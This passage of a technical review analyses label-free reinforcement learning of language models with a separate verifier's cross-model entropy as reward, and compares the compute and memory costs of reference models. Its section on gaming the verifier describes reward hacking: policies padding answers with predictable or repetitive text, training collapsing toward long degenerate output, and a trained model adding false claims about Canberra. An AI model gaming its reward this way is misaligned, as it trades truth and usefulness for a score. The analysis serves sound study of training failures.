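A second model can also score the policy's text directly. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) use a *verifier*, a separate frozen model that reads each response and assigns a probability to every token (word-piece). The cross-model entropy of a response with T tokens is

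CME = −(1/T) × [log q(token 1) + … + log q(token T)]

where q is the verifier's probability for a token, given the question and the earlier tokens. The reward is −CME, so the policy earns more for text that the verifier finds predictable. In their illustration, a thoughtful answer has a CME of 0.6, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 55%. An empty, circular answer has a CME of 3.4, or about 3%.

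The main version gives every token its own reward and compares it with the rewards of tokens at the same position in the policy's other responses. It doesn't rely on comparing final answers, so it works for open-ended requests, where a majority vote is impossible.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and had two stronger models compare their responses with those of their starting versions on 805 prompts. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of comparisons. They also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with eight different verifiers, including one with random weights, to test the verifier's effect. The table shows three of these verifiers.

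| Verifier | Wins against the untrained policy | Wins against Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, the policy's starting model | 63.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, about 4B parameters | 70.0% | 34.0% |

Every verifier with trained weights beat the random one, and larger verifiers generally did better. The smallest trained verifier, a 270M Gemma model, did worst among the trained ones. Within the Qwen family, the 1.5B verifier did no better than the 0.5B one. The best verifier was both larger and from another family, so family and size are confounded here as well.

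Reference size has opposite effects in CME and peer prediction. A CME verifier's predictions determine what the policy learns to write, so the policy picks up a weak verifier's habits, whereas a peer-prediction expert only has to measure how one answer relates to another.

The random verifier's 55.8% is about three standard errors above an even split, so part of the apparent gain does not come from the verifier's knowledge. Agnihotri and Kapoor raised the same concern about random rewards. The paper also gives two sizes for the main experiment's verifier, a Gemma model of about 4B parameters in the main text and a 1B one in the appendix, so it is unclear which size produced the main results.

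### Can the policy game an independent verifier?

A policy trained with an independent verifier can still learn to write text that is easy to predict. Gorbett and Shirazi are right that the policy can't game the signal through self-consistency, because the verifier is independent. A policy that gives the same answer to everything earns nothing extra just because its responses agree with each other.

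Their own derivation shows the problem. If the reward is the total log-probability of a response, its average over the policy's responses is

average reward = −H(policy) − KL(policy ‖ verifier)

H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its responses are, and KL measures how far its distribution is from the verifier's. The KL term moves the policy towards the verifier, but the entropy term rewards it for producing less varied responses. The reward is highest when the policy always writes the response that is most likely under the verifier, whether or not that response is true.

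Averaging CME over tokens rewards padding. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average CME of 0.6, and the policy adds 300 repetitive tokens at 0.05 each. The average drops to (60 + 15)/400 = 0.19, so the reward improves although the extra tokens add no information. Comparing tokens position by position probably limits this, because a response gains nothing at positions that no other response reaches, but it still favours a predictable word over an informative one.

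Other experiments show that this can happen in practice. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) added a likelihood bonus to the reward for following instructions. The average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while a rating of response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became very repetitive. The scoring model was a reference policy, probably the policy's own starting version, so the experiment didn't test a verifier from another family.

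*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) is closer to this case. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores text that the policy has written, and Gorbett and Shirazi describe their method as a form of it. In one setting, the teacher's signal favoured rare responses that were far too long and repetitive, and training amplified them until the policy collapsed. Training with two other teachers, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, failed in a similar way. In another setting, the same kind of signal favoured correct answers. A policy can therefore still game a separate scorer, though it doesn't always do so.

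Gorbett and Shirazi saw no such collapse, but they trained for only one pass over 5,000 prompts and acknowledge that longer training might cause it. They credit GRPO's penalty with limiting drift towards the verifier, but according to the settings in their appendix, they switched the penalty off.

One of their examples shows a milder version of the problem. Asked for the capital of Australia, the original model answered only "Canberra". The trained model added two false claims, that Canberra is the country's largest city and that it lies on the northern coast. An agreement reward on final answers wouldn't have encouraged these additions, since they don't change the answer.

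### What references of different sizes cost

A reference model uses compute to generate its samples and memory to hold its weights. Co-training two models of the same size doubles both, and a smaller partner adds less.

For a rough comparison, assume the compute needed to generate a response is proportional to the number of parameters and all responses have the same length. A 7B policy that writes 12 responses per question on each of two passes uses 12 × 7 × 2 = 168 units of compute per question. A frozen reference labels each question once, while a co-trained one labels it on both passes.

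The memory estimates here assume 2 bytes per weight for a model that only generates text. Training adds 2 bytes per weight for the gradient, 8 for the two running averages that the AdamW optimizer keeps and 2 for GRPO's penalty copy, for a total of 14. By this estimate, the 7B policy takes up 98 GB, not counting working memory.

| Reference for a 7B policy | Extra generation | Share of the policy's own | Extra memory | Qwen2.5-7B's score |
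|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own votes | 0 | 0% | 0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, frozen | 36 | 21% | 6 GB, while labelling | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, co-trained | 72 | 43% | 42 GB | 57.4 |
| Moving-average copy | 168 | 100% | 0 (already held for the penalty) | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, co-trained | 192 | 114% | 112 GB | 58.2 |

The small co-trained Qwen gave most of the Llama partner's benefit with well under half the extra compute and memory. A 0.8-point difference from single runs is a weak reason to use the larger partner, unless the trainer also wants an improved Llama.

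A much larger reference is practical if it is frozen and gives only a few answers per question. Twelve answers per question from a 72B model would take 864 units of compute, about five times as much as the policy's generation. One answer would take 72, the same as co-training the 3B model, though the 72B model would need 144 GB of memory while it labelled the questions. Whether one answer is enough depends on how much the 72B model's answers vary between samples.

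Verifiers and experts only read text, which is much faster than generating the same number of tokens. Gorbett and Shirazi's method takes one pass through the verifier per response, and they ran each experiment on a single 48 GB GPU. Peer prediction compares every pair of answers, so a group of 12 responses takes 132 passes for the pairs and 12 for the answers on their own. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, scoring two 8B models on 37,000 questions with a 7B expert took 20 to 80 GPU-hours, while judging one 8B model with a 7B judge took 10 to 30.
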